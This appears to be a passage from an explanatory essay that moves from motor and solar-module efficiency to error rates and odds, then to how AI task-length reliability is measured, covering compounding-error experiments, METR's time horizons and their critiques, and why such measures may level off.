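The 2011 motor is from the Nissan Leaf, a mass-produced electric car. The 2025 motor is a 12.7-kilogram prototype from the British manufacturer YASA that briefly reached 750 kilowatts. YASA expects it to sustain 350–400 kilowatts, or around 30 kilowatts per kilogram, so part of the 40-fold gain comes from comparing a prototype's brief peak with a production motor.

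A motor's power is its torque multiplied by its speed, so engineers can raise power per kilogram by making the motor spin faster. Eventually the rotor would tear itself apart. Heat sets another limit. If the cooling system can remove heat at a rate *Q* and the motor's efficiency is *η*, the highest power it can sustain is

$$P = Q\,\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$$

Ten kilowatts of cooling is enough for a motor delivering 190 kilowatts at 95% efficiency, 390 at 97.5% or 990 at 99%. The last few points of efficiency save little electricity, but they allow a motor of the same size to deliver several times as much power, if nothing else limits it.

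For solar modules, the price per watt is the price per square metre divided by the watts that each square metre produces. Efficiency rose only 1.7-fold, so most of the thousandfold fall in the price per watt came from a fall of about 600-fold in the price per square metre. At 10 cents per watt, a module with 25% efficiency costs about $25 per square metre. Raising its efficiency to silicon's limit of 29.4% would lower the price per watt by only 15% if the price per square metre stayed the same. Many Chinese manufacturers were losing money at 2025 prices, so their costs had not fallen quite as far as their prices.

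### Percentages, error rates and odds

The expression *η*/(1 − *η*) in the motor formula also measures odds, the ratio of successes to failures. For a system that carries out a task in steps, the table shows how its reliability looks on different scales:

| Success per step | Error rate | Odds | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 9 to 1 | 7 |
| 99% | 1% | 99 to 1 | 69 |
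| 99.9% | 0.1% | 999 to 1 | 693 |
| 99.99% | 0.01% | 9,999 to 1 | 6,931 |

The last column assumes that every step succeeds with the same probability *p*, that errors are independent and that a single error ruins the task. The chance of completing *n* steps is then *pⁿ*. Setting this to one half gives

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

When the error rate is small, ln *p* is close to minus the error rate, so *n* is about 0.69 divided by the error rate. Halving the error rate doubles the length of task the system can complete. The number of steps has no maximum, even though success per step can't exceed 100%.

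The most useful scale depends on the job. For someone who asks single questions, raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% prevents about one wrong answer per 110 questions. For someone who needs 500 steps in a row to be right, it raises the chance of success from 0.7% to 61%.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has evenly spaced units like those on a thermometer. A one-point gain on a benchmark may reflect a large or small improvement, so the shape of a score curve doesn't establish whether progress has slowed or sped up.

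### Tests of long tasks

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the step formula to argue that short tests can make progress look slower than it is. Suppose the length of task a model completes half the time doubles at a steady rate, from 1 step to 2, 4, 8 and 16. The success rate per step then rises from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92% and 96%. The gains in that rate shrink from 21 percentage points to 4, although the task length keeps doubling.

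They then tested how well models carry out a long task when given both the plan and the necessary facts. Each model received a list of common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. In every turn it got one word and had to look up that word's number and add it to a running total.

All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even the best of this group, a model with 32 billion parameters, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. At a constant success rate of 99% per turn, that would have taken 69 turns, so the models must have become less reliable as the task went on.

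To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with a chosen mixture of right and wrong ones. The more wrong answers a model's record contained, the more often the model was wrong at turn 100. Errors therefore made later errors more likely, whereas the formula assumes that they are independent. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 if their record contained no mistakes, but they were just as prone to this effect. Models trained to reason before answering did not show it, even when every earlier answer was wrong. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning rewards success rather than a likely continuation of the text.

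The researchers also gave leading models of the time many words at once and looked for the longest list they could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. The last column is the success rate per step that would produce this result if errors were independent:

| Model | Steps | Implied success per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.990% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.948% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.942% |
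| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.814% |

A difference of less than 0.2 percentage points per step corresponds to an 18-fold difference in length. But adding numbers is much simpler than most work, and models got no credit in the test for correcting a mistake. When mistakes are easy to undo, a model could complete much longer tasks than its error rate suggests.

### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes people. It pays skilled people to attempt tasks, mostly in software, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI model on the same tasks and fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which this curve crosses 50%. The horizon measures task difficulty, not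 how long the model works. Models are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. The best public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about one hour in March 2025. In January, METR (2026) gave a slower doubling time of about seven months for 2019–2025, or a little over threefold growth a year.

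If a model were equally likely to fail in every hour of a task, a one-hour horizon would mean a 50% success rate per hour, and a 27-hour horizon would mean 97.5%. A further tenfold increase in the horizon would require 99.7%. But a horizon also reflects which tasks a model can do, not only how often it makes mistakes. On tasks of around two hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

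The horizons are also uncertain because few tasks are long enough to test the best models, and the times people take on long tasks are more often estimated than measured. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a model with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours and a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR warned in May that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had then. The November update added longer tasks.

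ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested how errors in the human times affect the horizons and their doubling time. A consistent error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. At the current pace, an error of that size would shift a forecast of when models will reach a given horizon by only about four months. One untested possibility is that METR's most skilled people attempted the hardest tasks, which could make the doubling time wrong too.

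Equal proportional increases in an AI's time horizon, which is measured in human task time, do not always mean equal improvements in AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) re-analysed results from 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking humans 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

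METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and results that a program can check. The people who set the times were new to each task, so an employee who knows the project might need less time. Models do worse on less tidy work. In the November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

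*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. An extrapolation of METR's trend gave a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success for September 2026. Naam puts this at 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. However, the 26.7 hours comes from converting scores on a different index of AI ability and is not a METR measurement. Some staff requests may also have been impossible for any model to fulfil.

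Impossible tasks strongly affect horizons measured at high success rates. If a quarter of tasks at every length are impossible, even a perfect model succeeds on only 75%, so it has no 80% horizon. Its 50% horizon would still have no maximum. METR cites sensitivity to broken tasks as one reason it doesn't report a 99% horizon.

### Why an open-ended measure can still flatten

A measure can level off even if its definition sets no maximum. The clock speed of Intel's processors rose from 33 megahertz in 1990 to 3.8 gigahertz in 2004, a factor of 115. Over the next 20 years it rose only to about 6.2 gigahertz, because faster switching produced more heat than the chips could get rid of. Manufacturers added more processor cores instead.

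The length of tasks that models can complete could level off because of errors that better models don't remove. Suppose one step in 1,000 fails for outside reasons, such as an ambiguous instruction or a faulty tool. Even a model that made no mistakes of its own could then complete tasks of at most about 693 steps half the time. This limit is conditional, because a model that can ask a question or notice the failure and retry could go further.

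Training may also become less effective as tasks get longer. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer, but the result of a long task, such as choosing a direction for research, may take months to confirm.

Measuring progress also takes more work as tasks get longer. Timing two people on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours requires 3,200 hours of skilled work. For 270-hour tasks, it would require 27,000 hours, or more than 13 working years. Reported horizons could therefore level off because testers run out of suitable tasks, even if the models keep improving.

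Past growth is a poor guide to where a curve will level off. METR doesn't fit an S-shaped curve to its data because the early part of such a curve looks exponential, so tiny changes in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling. In the standard S-curve, the growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached. If the horizon were going to level off at 270 hours, the growth rate at 27 hours would be only 10% lower than at the start, and the doubling time would have lengthened from 3.6 months to 4. METR would have difficulty detecting a change that small because it has so few long tasks to measure.
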